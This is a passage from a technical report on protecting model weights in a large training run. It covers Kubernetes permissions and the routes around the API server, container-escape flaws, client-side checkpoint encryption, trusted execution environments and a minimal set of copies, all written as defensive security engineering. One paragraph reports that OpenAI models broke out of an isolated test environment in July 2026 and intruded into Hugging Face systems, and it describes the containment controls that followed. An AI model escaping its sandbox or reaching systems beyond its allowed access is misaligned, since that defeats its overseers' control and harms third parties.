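Role-based access control (RBAC) determines which requests the API server accepts. A role lists actions, such as reading or creating, and the kinds of objects they apply to. The operator binds the role to a person or service account, either in one namespace or across the cluster.

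Some permissions give far more power than their names suggest. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* describes these:

| Permission | What its holder can do |
|---|---|
| Create pods in a namespace | Mount the namespace's storage, use its Secrets and act as any of its service accounts |
| Create privileged pods | Gain access to the host that runs the pod |
| Read, list or watch Secrets | Collect passwords, keys and tokens |
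| Create persistent volumes | Open the host's own filesystem, and from there read other containers' data |
| Use a host's "proxy" resource | Run commands in every pod on that host |
| Issue service account tokens or approve client certificates | Log in as another program or user |
| Escalate, bind or impersonate | Gain rights that their own role does not include |
| Change admission webhooks | Read every object that the webhook checks, and sometimes alter it |
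| Edit a namespace's labels | Loosen the security rules for its pods |

A user who is allowed to create only higher-level objects, such as deployments, can still create pods indirectly, because the controller manager creates them from those objects.

The proxy permission is a particular risk because monitoring tools often request it. An operator who grants a tool read-only access to collect statistics also lets it run programs in containers, because some of the kubelet's commands run over connections that begin as a read request. In the worked run, a flaw in a monitoring tool with this permission on all hosts would let an attacker run code inside all 2,048 training containers, next to the weights. According to the Kubernetes blog, narrower kubelet permissions became a stable feature in version 1.36, released in April 2026, so monitoring tools no longer need the broad one.

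Security products can create the same problem. Many request permission to view all Secrets in the cluster, and *Securing a Cluster* treats a product with that permission as an administrator. Members of the built-in group system:masters bypass every permission check, even if their roles are deleted.

Attackers can also avoid the API server altogether. The Kubernetes documentation describes four routes:

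- **The kubelet's own network port.** Anyone who gets through can run commands in the host's containers. The kubelet accepts anonymous requests by default, though most Kubernetes providers change this.
- **etcd.** Any certificate that etcd trusts for client access normally gives full access to the data, even one issued only for health checks.
- **Files on the host.** The kubelet can start pods from a local folder. If such a pod names an invalid namespace, it doesn't appear in the API server's records.
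- **The container runtime's local socket.** A program with access to it can start containers or interact with running ones.

These requests all bypass the admission policies, and those sent directly to the kubelet or etcd don't appear in the Kubernetes audit log. An operator who relies on that log could miss the theft, so the hosts and storage servers need their own logging.

### Admission policies and network policies

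RBAC controls which kinds of objects a user can create, and admission policies control what those objects can contain. Kubernetes includes ready-made security standards for pods. Baseline blocks known ways of gaining control of a host, while Restricted also requires programs to run without root.

Training pods often need exceptions from these standards, for example to use the host's network directly. An operator can offset this with a rule that admits pods to the training namespace only if they use one approved container image, identified by its cryptographic hash, and one approved command. The job could then restart freely, but an attacker with an engineer's stolen account could not start the ten-line program that copies checkpoints. The operator would have to prevent that account from changing the rule or the namespace's labels.

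Network policies control which connections a pod may open or accept. By default, Kubernetes allows all of them. An operator can deny all outgoing traffic from a namespace and then list the exceptions. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* describes several limits:

- A separate network plugin has to enforce the policies. Without a suitable plugin, Kubernetes accepts a policy but it has no effect.
- Most plugins do not apply the policies to pods that use the host's network directly.
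- A general ban is certain to cover only the common protocols TCP, UDP and SCTP.
- The policies cannot log blocked connections.

The second limit matters for training because pods often use the host's network for speed. The fast network between GPUs creates another gap, since RDMA traffic bypasses the operating system, where most plugins apply their rules. The worked run would therefore need filters in the switches, or a GPU network with no connection to the outside. These barriers are also harder to remove, since an attacker who takes over the API server can delete every network policy but can't reconfigure a switch unless the same credentials control both.

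### Flaws in container software and the size of the code

A flaw in the software that creates containers can let a program escape its container and reach the host. Most container runtimes rely on a small program called runc, and GPU clusters usually add NVIDIA's Container Toolkit.

| Software | Flaw | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| runc, January 2024 (CVE-2024-21626) | An open link to the host's files remained available to a new container | A malicious container reaches the host's filesystem |
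| runc, November 2025 (three flaws, including CVE-2025-31133) | An attacker could redirect file operations while a container was starting | Escape to the host, or a crash |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, September 2024 (CVE-2024-0132) | A file could change between the security check and its use | A malicious image reaches the host's filesystem |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, July 2025 (CVE-2025-23266) | A start-up step trusted settings from the container image | A malicious image runs code on the host with elevated rights |

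An attacker has to get a malicious image or container onto a training host to use any of these flaws. A cluster that runs only the operator's own images is less exposed, but a state could tamper with the public software that engineers build them from. An escape would give the attacker one training host, which holds only a 64th of the working weights but may also hold the storage token that opens every checkpoint.

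Two defences against escapes have recently matured in Kubernetes. User namespaces, which became stable in version 1.36, make the root user inside a container an ordinary user on the host, so a program that escapes has few rights there. InfoQ (2026) calls them the release's most prominent security addition. User namespaces leave the kubelet and the other Kubernetes software on the host running as root, but the second defence lets that software run as an ordinary user too. It first appeared as an experimental feature in 2021 and moved to beta in version 1.37 (Kubernetes, 2026). *Securing a Cluster* advises operators to disable beta features when in doubt, because they may contain flaws. Neither defence gives a container its own kernel, so a zero-day in the host's kernel could defeat both.

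New features can also create copies of the weights. Version 1.37, from August 2026, introduced experimental pod checkpoints, which save a running pod so that it can be restored later (Kubernetes, 2026). Restoring a running program requires its memory, so a training pod's checkpoint could contain readable weights from the host's memory, outside the folders that the operator protects. The training program already saves everything a restart needs, so the operator can leave this feature off.

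Kubernetes release announcements list the number of features and contributors, not lines of code. Version 1.36 contained 70 enhancements from 491 people at 106 companies, according to InfoQ. The code is open source, so an operator could count the lines in the components it runs. A fair count would include the container runtime, the plugins and the Container Toolkit, which come from separate projects.

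### OpenAI's research clusters in 2024 and 2026

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is a rare public account of a large training cluster. At the time, the company ran its research on Kubernetes in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It used role-based access control (RBAC) to limit permissions, and admission policies to limit container privileges and network access. By default, it blocked outgoing traffic except to listed destinations.

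OpenAI built a service called AccessManager to handle employees' access requests. Access to storage that held model weights required approval from several people, and the grants expired unless someone renewed them. GPT-4 suggested narrower roles to people who asked for access, and humans checked the suggestions. Engineers also needed several approvals before deploying changes to the infrastructure's code.

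RAND stressed that too many people had permanent access to the weights, and these rules address that weakness. The rules do less about the credentials of training jobs, which have to work at every restart. OpenAI did not report how many people could approve access or how long the grants lasted. It also introduced its list of protections for weights with "may include", so the list is not a firm commitment.

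In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and intruded into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company then changed its research clusters. OpenAI required stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code, removed potentially vulnerable shared services, and reduced standing privileges, the permissions that people or programs hold all the time.

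The hardening plan in OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives more detail. The plan assumes that an attacker may take over any single workload, service or host, including through a zero-day. It differs from the 2024 account in several ways:

| Area | June 2024 | August 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted code | Some higher-risk tasks ran in gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a container and the host's kernel | All high-risk or untrusted model code runs in virtual machines, which have their own kernels |
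| Outgoing traffic | Denied by default, with a list of exceptions | Fewer exceptions, plus separate firewalls that workloads should not be able to change |
| Monitoring | Details withheld | Control-plane activity, permissions, networks and hosts, with decoys to reveal intruders |

OpenAI designed the plan mainly to contain its own models, but the same barriers would hinder a thief trying to send weights out of a compromised training host. OpenAI wrote that blocking direct internet access was not enough when workloads could reach and exploit other services with outside connections. The worked run doesn't need such services during pretraining. Engineers can pack all the required software into the container image before the run and let the hosts connect only to each other, the storage system and the control plane. Reinforcement learning with web tools is harder to isolate.

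OpenAI reported that the changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still paused until engineers could move them to environments that met the new standard. An operator who sets up these barriers before a run starts would avoid stopping it later to add them.

### Slurm on Kubernetes

Some companies run Slurm and Kubernetes together. SchedMD develops Slinky for this, and the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius have their own systems, SUNK and Soperator. Researchers can keep using Slurm's commands while Kubernetes manages the hosts and runs online services on the same cluster.

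In the usual arrangement, Slurm's controller and agents run inside Kubernetes pods. Kubernetes starts an agent pod on each training host, and Slurm then starts the training processes inside that pod. This adds Slurm to the trusted computing base without removing any core component of Kubernetes. It also adds a management program that creates and updates the Slurm pods and needs some of the powerful permissions listed above.

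The two systems can weaken each other's security. The key that Slurm's programs share is typically stored in a Kubernetes Secret, so anyone who can read Secrets in that namespace could forge a Slurm credential for the training account, even without a Slurm account. An operator who has limited Slurm's users would therefore also have to check every Kubernetes role.

Slinky can also have Slurm assign ordinary Kubernetes pods to hosts. Slurm then does the work of the Kubernetes scheduler, but the API server, etcd and the kubelets still control the hosts.

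| Setup | Control software | Main privileged software on each training host |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm alone | Slurm controller | Slurm agent and step process |
| Kubernetes alone | API server, etcd, scheduler, controller manager | Kubelet, container runtime, and GPU, storage and network plugins |
| Slurm inside Kubernetes pods | Both sets, plus a management program | Both sets |
| Slurm as the scheduler for Kubernetes | Kubernetes control plane, Slurm controller and a program that connects them | Same as Kubernetes alone |

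The table leaves out the operating system and the GPU driver, which every setup needs. Slurm clusters that use containers also need a container runtime and often NVIDIA's toolkit, so the first two rows differ less in practice.

The worked run needs only Slurm or Kubernetes, because either can start its processes, replace failed hosts and restart the job. A company that wants Slurm for training and Kubernetes for its online services can run them on separate hosts with separate credentials. It could no longer move machines quickly between the two, but a flaw in the Kubernetes cluster would not give an attacker control of the training hosts.

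## Encrypting checkpoints and the memory of the training process

Encryption stops an attacker who can start jobs under the training account only if that account cannot access the key. The available methods differ mainly in who can still read the weights once encryption is on.

### Four places to encrypt a checkpoint

| Where encryption happens | Who can still read the weights | What it protects against |
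|---|---|---|
| Storage disks | Storage servers and their administrators, training hosts, any job with permission to read the files | Theft or careless disposal of a disk |
| Filesystem client | Operating system and administrators of the training hosts, helper processes, any permitted job on a host with the key | A compromised storage server |
| Training process (client-side encryption) | Training process, operating system and administrators of its host, GPU | Compromised helper processes, storage clients and storage servers |
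| GPU | GPU, its firmware and the programs it runs | A compromised host |

With disk encryption, the storage servers hold the key and decrypt the data at every read, so repair software, backup machines and storage administrators can still read the weights. Encrypting network traffic, as Lustre's skpi mode does, protects the weights only between the client and the servers.

If the filesystem client encrypts the files, the servers receive only unreadable data. But the client decrypts them for any permitted program on the host, and the files in shared memory and the page cache may remain readable.

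Client-side encryption happens before the helper processes receive the data, so the files in shared memory, the page cache, storage servers, snapshots and trash contain only encrypted shards. On the host, the weights remain readable in the two pinned buffers, where an administrator could find both the weights and the key.

Encryption on the GPU would protect those buffers too, but current chips don't fully provide it. NVIDIA's confidential mode protects the link between the GPU and the CPU. The GPU encrypts data that leaves its memory, and software on the CPU holds the matching key and decrypts it. An operator could write a GPU program that encrypts checkpoints with a separate key, but that key would have to reach the GPU through host software that could copy it.

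Client-side encryption is therefore the strongest of the four that an operator can add to an ordinary cluster today.

### A design for client-side encryption

The design needs two kinds of key. A data key is 32 random bytes that encrypt a single checkpoint. A master key encrypts, or wraps, the data keys, and stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. A small key service in front of the module decides which programs may have a data key. A save then works like this:

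1. The coordinating process asks the key service for a new data key. The service creates one, stores a wrapped copy and returns the readable key over an encrypted connection. The coordinator passes it to the other processes the same way.
2. Each process cuts its files into chunks of 16 MiB (about 16.8 million bytes) and encrypts each chunk with AES-GCM, a standard method that also produces a 16-byte tag. Anyone with the key can use the tag to check that the chunk is unchanged.
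3. The tag also covers a label with the run, the step, the file name and the chunk's position.
4. The process writes the encrypted chunks to shared memory, and the helper processes upload them as usual.
5. Once all files have arrived, the coordinator lists them in a manifest, with a hash (a short fingerprint) of each encrypted file and the step number. The key service signs the manifest.

The metadata file should go through the same steps. Encryption adds 28 bytes per chunk, or about 13 MB for an 8.05 TB checkpoint.

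Many designs store the wrapped key next to the data, which is convenient but makes deletion harder because a snapshot would preserve both the checkpoint and its wrapped key. Anyone with access to the master key could then still decrypt the checkpoint. If only the key service stores the wrapped keys, deleting one there makes every leftover copy of that checkpoint unreadable, including those in snapshots, trash cans and tape archives. The worked run's 5,700 wrapped keys would take up less than half a megabyte. The operator must also remove deleted keys from the service's own backups.

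Chunks make resharding at load time possible because a process that needs a few rows of a shard can fetch just the chunks that contain them. It must read each of those chunks completely before it can check its authentication tag.

### Limits and costs of AES-GCM

AES-GCM generates a stream of random-looking bits from the key and a nonce, a number that must differ for every chunk. It combines the stream with the data by XOR, an operation that gives 1 wherever two bits differ. It then computes the tag T from the encrypted data C:

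T = GHASH_H(C) ⊕ s(N)

Here GHASH_H is a polynomial whose variable is a secret number H derived from the key, and s(N) is a mask that depends on the key and the nonce N. If two chunks share a nonce, the masks cancel:

T₁ ⊕ T₂ = GHASH_H(C₁) ⊕ GHASH_H(C₂)

The attacker can solve this equation for H and then forge tags, as Packt's *GCM security* explains. The bit streams also cancel, so an attacker who knows the contents of one chunk can read the other.

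Processes can make repeats unlikely by choosing 96-bit nonces at random. The chance that any two of *n* nonces coincide is about n²/2⁹⁷. NIST, which publishes the AES-GCM standard, requires this chance to be at most 2⁻³², which AWS translates into a limit of 2³² encryptions per key. A checkpoint of the worked run has about 480,000 chunks, so one key can encrypt 2³² / 480,000 ≈ 8,950 checkpoints. That covers the planned 5,700, but saving every 115 seconds would exceed the limit more than fourfold.

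The total amount of data encrypted under one key sets a tighter limit. According to AWS, after 2⁶⁸ bytes an attacker has a 50 percent chance of telling which of two known messages a piece of encrypted data contains. The chance grows with the square of the amount, so AWS's stricter margin of 2⁻³² allows about 6.4 PB, or 790 checkpoints. Exceeding it would not reveal the weights, but using a new data key for every checkpoint avoids both limits with almost no extra work. *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)*, by Preuß Mattsson, shows that random nonces reduce the method's security below 128 bits when one key encrypts many messages, and changing keys also helps with this weakness.

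Generating nonces with a counter would avoid random collisions, but a run that returns to an older checkpoint could reuse a nonce for different weights, and the run in the worked example restarts about 420 times. *AES-GCM-SIV* (Gueron, 2019) describes a variant of AES-GCM that limits the damage from a repeated nonce but has to process each chunk twice. Using a new key for each checkpoint makes this variant unnecessary here.

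The encryption itself takes little processor time. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 13.9 GB per second for AES-GCM with 256-bit keys on one core of a recent Intel server processor. At that speed, encrypting the 3.9 GB that each host of the worked run saves would take 0.28 seconds. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, reached only 1.82 GB per second with OpenSSL, a common encryption library. At that speed, one core would need 2.2 seconds per save, or 3.4 hours in total over 54 days.

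Eight training processes encrypting in parallel would finish in under 0.3 seconds even at the slower speed. Encryption can run in the background after the snapshot, so the GPUs don't have to wait for it. Hashing the files for the manifest takes a similar amount of time.

### Altered, swapped and outdated shards

An attacker who controls the storage servers could change shards as well as read them. If the attacker alters bytes in a file, its tags no longer match and the loading program stops. If the attacker swaps two shards of the same checkpoint, their labels don't match their new positions. A shard from an earlier checkpoint fails because it was encrypted with a different data key. Programs must check the tags before they interpret any of the data, so that a tampered pickle file can't run its instructions.

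Tags alone don't protect against someone who has the data key, because the same key creates and checks them, as with MUNGE. An evaluation job that is allowed to read a checkpoint could produce forged chunks with valid tags. The signed manifest prevents this because any job can check its signature with a public key, but only the training job can have the key service create the signature.

A complete old checkpoint is harder to detect because its signature is genuine. An attacker could hide everything saved in the past week and present last Monday's files as the newest. The run would repeat a week of work, and the attacker could do this again later. To prevent this, the key service records the step number of the latest signed manifest, and the loading program compares it with the checkpoint's step number before it starts. Operators sometimes go back on purpose, for example after a numerical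 error, so the service also needs a way for two people to approve an older step.

Encryption doesn't stop an attacker from deleting files, so the operator still needs the daily copies that the training account cannot delete.

### Which machines receive a key

The key service should release keys only after attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of the code and firmware that a machine is running. The exchange has four steps:

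1. The key service sends the machine a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old statement.
2. The machine's hardware signs a report with this number, hashes of the firmware, operating system and software image, and a temporary public key.
3. The service checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and compares the hashes with an approved list.
4. The service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key, so only that machine can read it.

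The attacker who uses a flaw in the scheduler to start a ten-line program under the training account can still get the files from the storage servers. But the program's image isn't on the approved list, so the key service doesn't release the key and the attacker can't read the 8 TB of data.

This protection fails if the approved image runs any command it is given. An image with a Python interpreter has the same hash whether it starts the training program or a thief's script. The image must therefore run only one fixed command or accept only signed jobs.

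Any code inside a job that passes every check can still read the whole checkpoint. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running training program doesn't need a key, since the program already holds the weights in memory. Keys for evaluation and fine-tuning jobs, however, could be limited to the daily 16-bit exports.

The key service also lets the operator monitor access to checkpoints in one place. The worked run needs a key for loading about eight times a day, always for the newest checkpoint, so a request for an old checkpoint's key, or 50 requests in an hour, would stand out. A thief's reads from the storage system could be hard to notice among its normal traffic. The service could require human approval for old keys, but a thief who gets the newest key can still decrypt a complete set of weights.

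### The danger of lost keys

Nobody can read any checkpoint without the master key, so an attacker who wants to stop the run could erase the one small device that holds the key instead of destroying thousands of files. The run also can't restart without the key service, so if the service is down when a restart is needed, 16,384 GPUs would sit idle until it recovers.

Storing the master key in several hardware modules in different rooms protects against equipment failure. The operator could also split the key into five shares, any three of which restore it, and give each to a different person. This protects against a disaster that destroys every module, but three colluding insiders could then rebuild the key outside any module, which RAND's SL5 benchmark forbids.

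Regularly testing the keys reduces the risk of losing the run. The GPUs hold the complete state while training continues, so a lost key does no harm until the next failure. If a test program has the key service unwrap the newest data key after every save, the operator learns of a problem within 14 minutes. The training program can then save again under a new master key, normally well before the next failure.

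### Trusted execution environments

Client-side encryption of checkpoints still leaves readable weights in the memory of the training process and its GPUs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects this memory from the host's operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are TEEs that run a confidential virtual machine, a complete guest operating system whose memory the processor encrypts with a key the host never has.

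A program in the confidential machine can use ordinary network cards and disks, but only through a shared buffer in unprotected memory. The program must encrypt its data before placing it there. The client-side design already does this for checkpoints, so it works in such a machine unchanged.

NVIDIA extended the protection to its GPUs with the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works from patents, open-source drivers and experiments:

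1. When the GPU starts, its security processor checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware.
2. The GPU and the driver inside the confidential virtual machine agree on a secret, from which they derive separate keys for each kind of traffic.
3. A hardware firewall blocks the host from the protected region of GPU memory and from most of the GPU's control registers.
4. The GPU signs an attestation report with a key that derives from a secret burned into the chip. The report contains 64 measurements, which a verifier compares with reference values from NVIDIA.
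5. Data passes between the two protected areas in encrypted form, through a buffer that the host can see.

The verifier also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether any certificate has been revoked. An isolated training cluster would need a local copy of both services. NVIDIA becomes part of the trusted computing base for attestation as well as for the chip.

TEEs do little to protect weights from an attack through the scheduler if the scheduler's agent runs as root inside the confidential virtual machine. Slurm's agent or the kubelet can then read the weights just as it could without a TEE. If the agent runs outside and can only start and stop the machine, an attacker who takes it over can halt the run but can't read its memory directly.

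### What TEEs cost in training

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, and their June 2026 paper is best known for its finding that confidential computing slows AI models by only 1 to 3 percent. That figure is for inference, where a finished model answers requests, and holds only for well-configured software. For training on eight B200 GPUs in one host, they measured a larger slowdown:

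| Training run on eight GPUs | Step time without protection | Step time with protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41-billion-parameter model, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The paper's summary gives a slowdown of 10 to 13 percent for training and leaves out the 8-bit result. That result matters for a run like DeepSeek-V3's, which used 8-bit numbers for most operations. The 54-day run in the worked example would take 60 days with an 11 percent slowdown and 67 days with a 24 percent slowdown.

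The arithmetic on the GPU runs at nearly full speed. The delay comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which exchange far more data in training than in most inference. Asad and Grunseid report a loss of about 10 percent for all-reduce, the operation that adds up numbers across GPUs. But they measured 185 GB per second without protection and 156 with it, a loss of 16 percent.

The company has an interest in a low figure, but it used the same host and disks for each pair of runs and changed only the protection. The paper assumes the TEE is secure. Its main limitation for the worked run is that it covers only one host.

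Traffic between hosts is likely to slow down much more. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so data must pass through the CPU on each host. On the test machine, the encrypted link between CPU and GPU carried about 10 GB per second, because only one CPU core at a time encrypted data for each GPU. A 400-gigabit network card can carry 50 GB per second, so a GPU with its own card could use only a fifth of the card's capacity. The worked run exchanges data among 2,048 hosts at every step, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between hosts.

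Lee and colleagues had reported much higher costs in January 2025. They studied data parallelism with the whole model on each GPU, where the GPUs pass gradients around a ring. With *n* GPUs, adding up the gradients takes n − 1 steps and distributing the result takes another n − 1. In every step, each GPU encrypts and authenticates what it sends, then decrypts and checks what it receives. One exchange therefore costs each GPU:

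4 × (n − 1) operations

GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI language model, needed 142 exchanges per training step. On four GPUs, this came to 1,704 operations (4 × 142 × 3), and training was 41.6 times slower. The average slowdown across six models was 8.68 times. When Lee and colleagues combined the gradients into fewer, larger transfers, GPT-2-XL's slowdown fell to 3.03 times on four GPUs and 1.62 times on two.

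These figures probably overstate the slowdown on newer hardware. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own GPU programs to imitate the encryption. They checked the imitation against a real H100 in confidential mode, but with only one GPU, which can't test the traffic between GPUs that caused most of the slowdown. Each GPU also processed just one text at a time for GPT-2-XL, so there was little computation and the delays made up a larger share of the running time. The B200 encrypts its links in hardware, and measurements on it are a better guide for training on one host.

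In both studies, the slowdown still comes from communication. Lee and colleagues expect the CPU's encryption to become the main bottleneck once training spans several hosts. A standard called TDISP would let GPUs and network cards join the protected area directly and avoid the detour, but Asad and Grunseid's machine did not support it. NVIDIA claims that its newer Vera Rubin racks encrypt every link among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to TechVerda's *Nvidia's Rubin* (2026). The worked run would fill 228 such racks and still need fast, protected links between them.

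### Weaknesses in NVIDIA's design

Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, tested one H100 with an AMD processor. They assumed an attacker who controls the host, and looked at each path between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU:

| Path or component | Finding | What an attacker on the host might do |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's management processor | Contents encrypted, queue information readable and changeable | Track commands, repeat them, reorder them or leave some out |
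| Memory transfers through that processor | Larger transfers take measurably longer | Estimate transfer sizes |
| Erasing GPU memory after use | Commands signed but readable, completion signals unprotected | Watch the erasure or falsify the signal that it has finished |
| Control registers | 1,042 fields still return values to the host | Unknown, because NVIDIA doesn't document them |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's software for GPU programs | Closed source | Unknown |

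None of the confirmed leaks exposes weights, but the weights travel through CUDA, the one path whose protection Gu and colleagues could not inspect. They suggest how that protection probably works but label this as speculation. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

The larger risk is the connection to the CPU. The confidential virtual machine holds the data before sending it to the GPU and can fully configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into that machine also defeats the GPU's protection. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of flaws in AMD's technology and four of flaws in Intel's. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with firmware updates, but an attacker with a state's resources may know of others.

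NVIDIA's threat model also excludes elaborate physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to read its memory. Opening the package would probably destroy the chip, though an attacker with a billion dollars might accept losing many chips.

### Decryption only inside the accelerator

The SL5 draft standard asks for a stronger arrangement, in which the accelerator (the GPU or a similar chip) protects itself without relying on the host. Thiergart and colleagues want data to arrive encrypted and leave encrypted, with readable weights only inside the accelerator. For a training run, the path would look like this:

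1. The accelerator proves its identity with a key that the manufacturer built in, and reports which firmware it started.
2. The key service sends a data key that only this accelerator can open. A protected store on the chip keeps the key out of the host's reach.
3. The accelerator blocks the host from part of its memory, then decrypts the checkpoint there.
4. It runs only signed code, down to individual operations, and encrypts everything it sends to other accelerators.
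5. To save a checkpoint, it encrypts its shard before the host can access the data again.

In the worked run, the pinned buffers, shared memory and page cache would then hold only encrypted data. The operating system and the scheduler's agent would lose direct access to the weights. Security would depend more on the accelerator's manufacturer, because the draft requires chips to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. A state that stole the signing key could produce malicious firmware that a chip would accept.

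Thiergart and colleagues name three gaps in current chips:

- The memory isolation and code checks of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, which include the B200, depend on the CPU's TEE.
- Commercial threat models leave out physical attacks, whereas the draft calls for tamper protection wherever data is readable, possibly with automatic erasure.
- No current product prevents composition attacks, in which a compromised host combines permitted operations to extract data.

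A simple composition attack could use two operations that are harmless on their own, one that adds two arrays and one that copies a result into memory the host can read. If the host has the accelerator add zeros to the weights and then export the result, it gets the weights, even though every operation has a valid signature.

*Ascend-CC* (2024), a research design for Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator, removes the host's CPU from the trusted computing base. The accelerator controls its own memory protection, and its firmware checks that operations run in an approved sequence, so the host can't rearrange them. The paper reports tests of generative AI models on a real chip and describes the design as practical.

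Thiergart and colleagues consider the approach promising but say it is an open question whether it is feasible for training. Their alternative is to fuse many operations into a few large programs and verify that none of them, alone or combined, can leak data. Operators could do this without the manufacturer's help, though it would make their software more complicated. The other features require new chips, which take years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

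OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) proposed a similar use of GPU keys. Each GPU would have its own cryptographic identity, and weights would stay encrypted until they were loaded onto the GPU. A thief who copied the files would also need a GPU that the owner had authorized to decrypt them. The proposal focuses on loading weights, which suits inference, but a training run also has to encrypt new weights when they leave the GPU, as the SL5 draft requires. OpenAI called the technology "still nascent", pointed to past flaws in TEEs on CPUs and said that success was "far from given".

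In August 2026, OpenAI could no longer rule out that its unreleased model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. Its announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), lists "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among stricter controls for its more capable models. It does not specify where the encryption takes place or who holds the keys, so the phrase could describe encrypted disks or keys held on GPUs. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. In September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating, which requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

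## The smallest set of components and copies

The worked run needs far fewer copies of its weights, and much less software around them, than an ordinary cluster provides. Suppose the operator keeps the last three checkpoints plus one for each of the run's 54 days. That makes 57 of the 5,700 checkpoints the program saves. At 8.05 TB each, they take up 459 TB, or 1.38 PB if the storage system keeps three copies of everything.

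The two tables below use the same three labels. A copy or component is necessary if a single pretraining run on fixed hosts can't continue without it. It is replaceable if the run needs its function but a smaller or safer substitute exists, and convenient if it only saves time or work.

### The copies

| Place | Copy | Complete sets of weights | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Master copy with optimizer state | 1 | 8 TB | Necessary |
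| GPU memory | Working weights | 32 | 43 TB | One set necessary, 31 replaceable at a high cost in speed |
| Host memory | Buffers, shared memory, page cache | Up to 4 | Up to 32 TB | One buffer necessary for saving, the rest convenient |
| Local disks | None, with swap and crash dumps off | 0 | 0 | Convenient |
| Remote storage | 57 checkpoints | 57 | 459 TB | Replaceable by nine encrypted checkpoints |
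| Evaluation | Latest 16-bit export, in storage and on evaluation hosts | 2 | 2.7 TB | Convenient |
| Synchronization | Inference engines and host memory, in later reinforcement learning | 8, plus up to 33 | 10.7 TB, plus up to 44 TB | Not part of this run |

Pretraining therefore involves up to 96 complete sets of weights and about 545 TB. Three-way replication of the stored files raises this to 212 sets and 1.47 PB.

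Storage holds 58 of the 96 sets and is the easiest place to cut. If the training process encrypts its checkpoints and the exports before writing them, only 36 readable sets remain. Of these, 33 are in GPU memory, two in the pinned buffers and one on the evaluation hosts.

### The components

| Component | Access to weights | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs with their firmware and driver | Direct | Necessary |
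| Training program and its libraries | Direct | Necessary |
| Host operating system | Direct | Necessary |
| Network cards and switches between hosts | Direct | Necessary |
| Helper processes that write checkpoints | Direct | Convenient |
| Storage client, servers, repair and backup software | Direct | Replaceable by storage that receives only ciphertext |
| Evaluation hosts | Direct | Convenient |
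| Scheduler's central programs | Indirect | Replaceable by a fixed list of hosts |
| Scheduler's agent on each host | Indirect | Replaceable by a small launcher |
| Shared authentication key or token service | Indirect | Replaceable by signatures |
| User directory and accounting database | Indirect | Convenient |
| Login hosts | Indirect | Convenient |
| Server for software images | Indirect | Replaceable by signed images from any source |
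| Monitoring agents with administrator rights | Indirect | Convenient |
| Controllers that restart hosts and update firmware | Indirect | Necessary |
| Storage for training text | Neither | Necessary |
| Dashboards that show the model's error | Neither | Convenient |

Fifteen of these components have access to the weights, seven of them directly, but only five are essential to the run. The components range in size from an operating system with millions of lines of code to an authentication key of a few dozen bytes. A component without access can still cause harm, for example if an attacker alters the training text.

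The controllers that restart hosts and update firmware are easy to overlook because they play no part in the training program. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends putting them on an isolated network of the highest sensitivity tier and vetting the firmware suppliers. It also points out that few companies make hardware for AI clusters, so buyers have little power to demand better firmware.

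### The minimum for one fixed run

The GPUs need one complete training state, divided among them, to compute the next step. Each host's part of the master copy and of Adam's averages exists nowhere else, so it is lost if the host fails. The run therefore needs a second copy of the state, either as an encrypted checkpoint in storage or as a live replica in other GPUs.

A live replica needs neither a storage system nor a key service, and it takes up little space. If the operator divides the GPUs into two groups that each hold a full state, each GPU stores about half a gigabyte more. But the replica doesn't survive these events:

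- **A power cut to the whole cluster.** If such an event happens about once a month, as assumed earlier, the chance of getting through 54 days without one is e^(−54/30), or about 17 percent.
- **A second failure during recovery.** Suppose that a failed group needs five minutes to recover. The other group alone has a failure about every 6.2 hours, so one would hit it during 1.3 percent of recoveries. With about 420 failures, that makes five or six occasions in 54 days on which the run might have no complete state left. The operator would need at least three groups.
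- **A software fault or a deliberate shutdown that stops every process.**
- **A numerical error or tampering that corrupts both groups.**

An encrypted checkpoint survives the first three, but it is lost if the operator loses the master key or if more disks fail than the storage can tolerate. A single checkpoint may also contain the corrupted values. The run must keep the previous checkpoint until the new one is complete, so the minimum is sometimes two checkpoints.

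Since a power cut is likely within 54 days, the encrypted checkpoint is the better choice. The operator can add seven daily copies to guard against corruption, for a total of nine checkpoints. These take up 72 TB, or 109 TB with a 6+3 erasure code, which is about a thirteenth of the 1.38 PB. Slow sabotage might go unnoticed for more than a week, so the operator could also keep one more checkpoint from each week of the run, which would add about 64 TB before redundancy.

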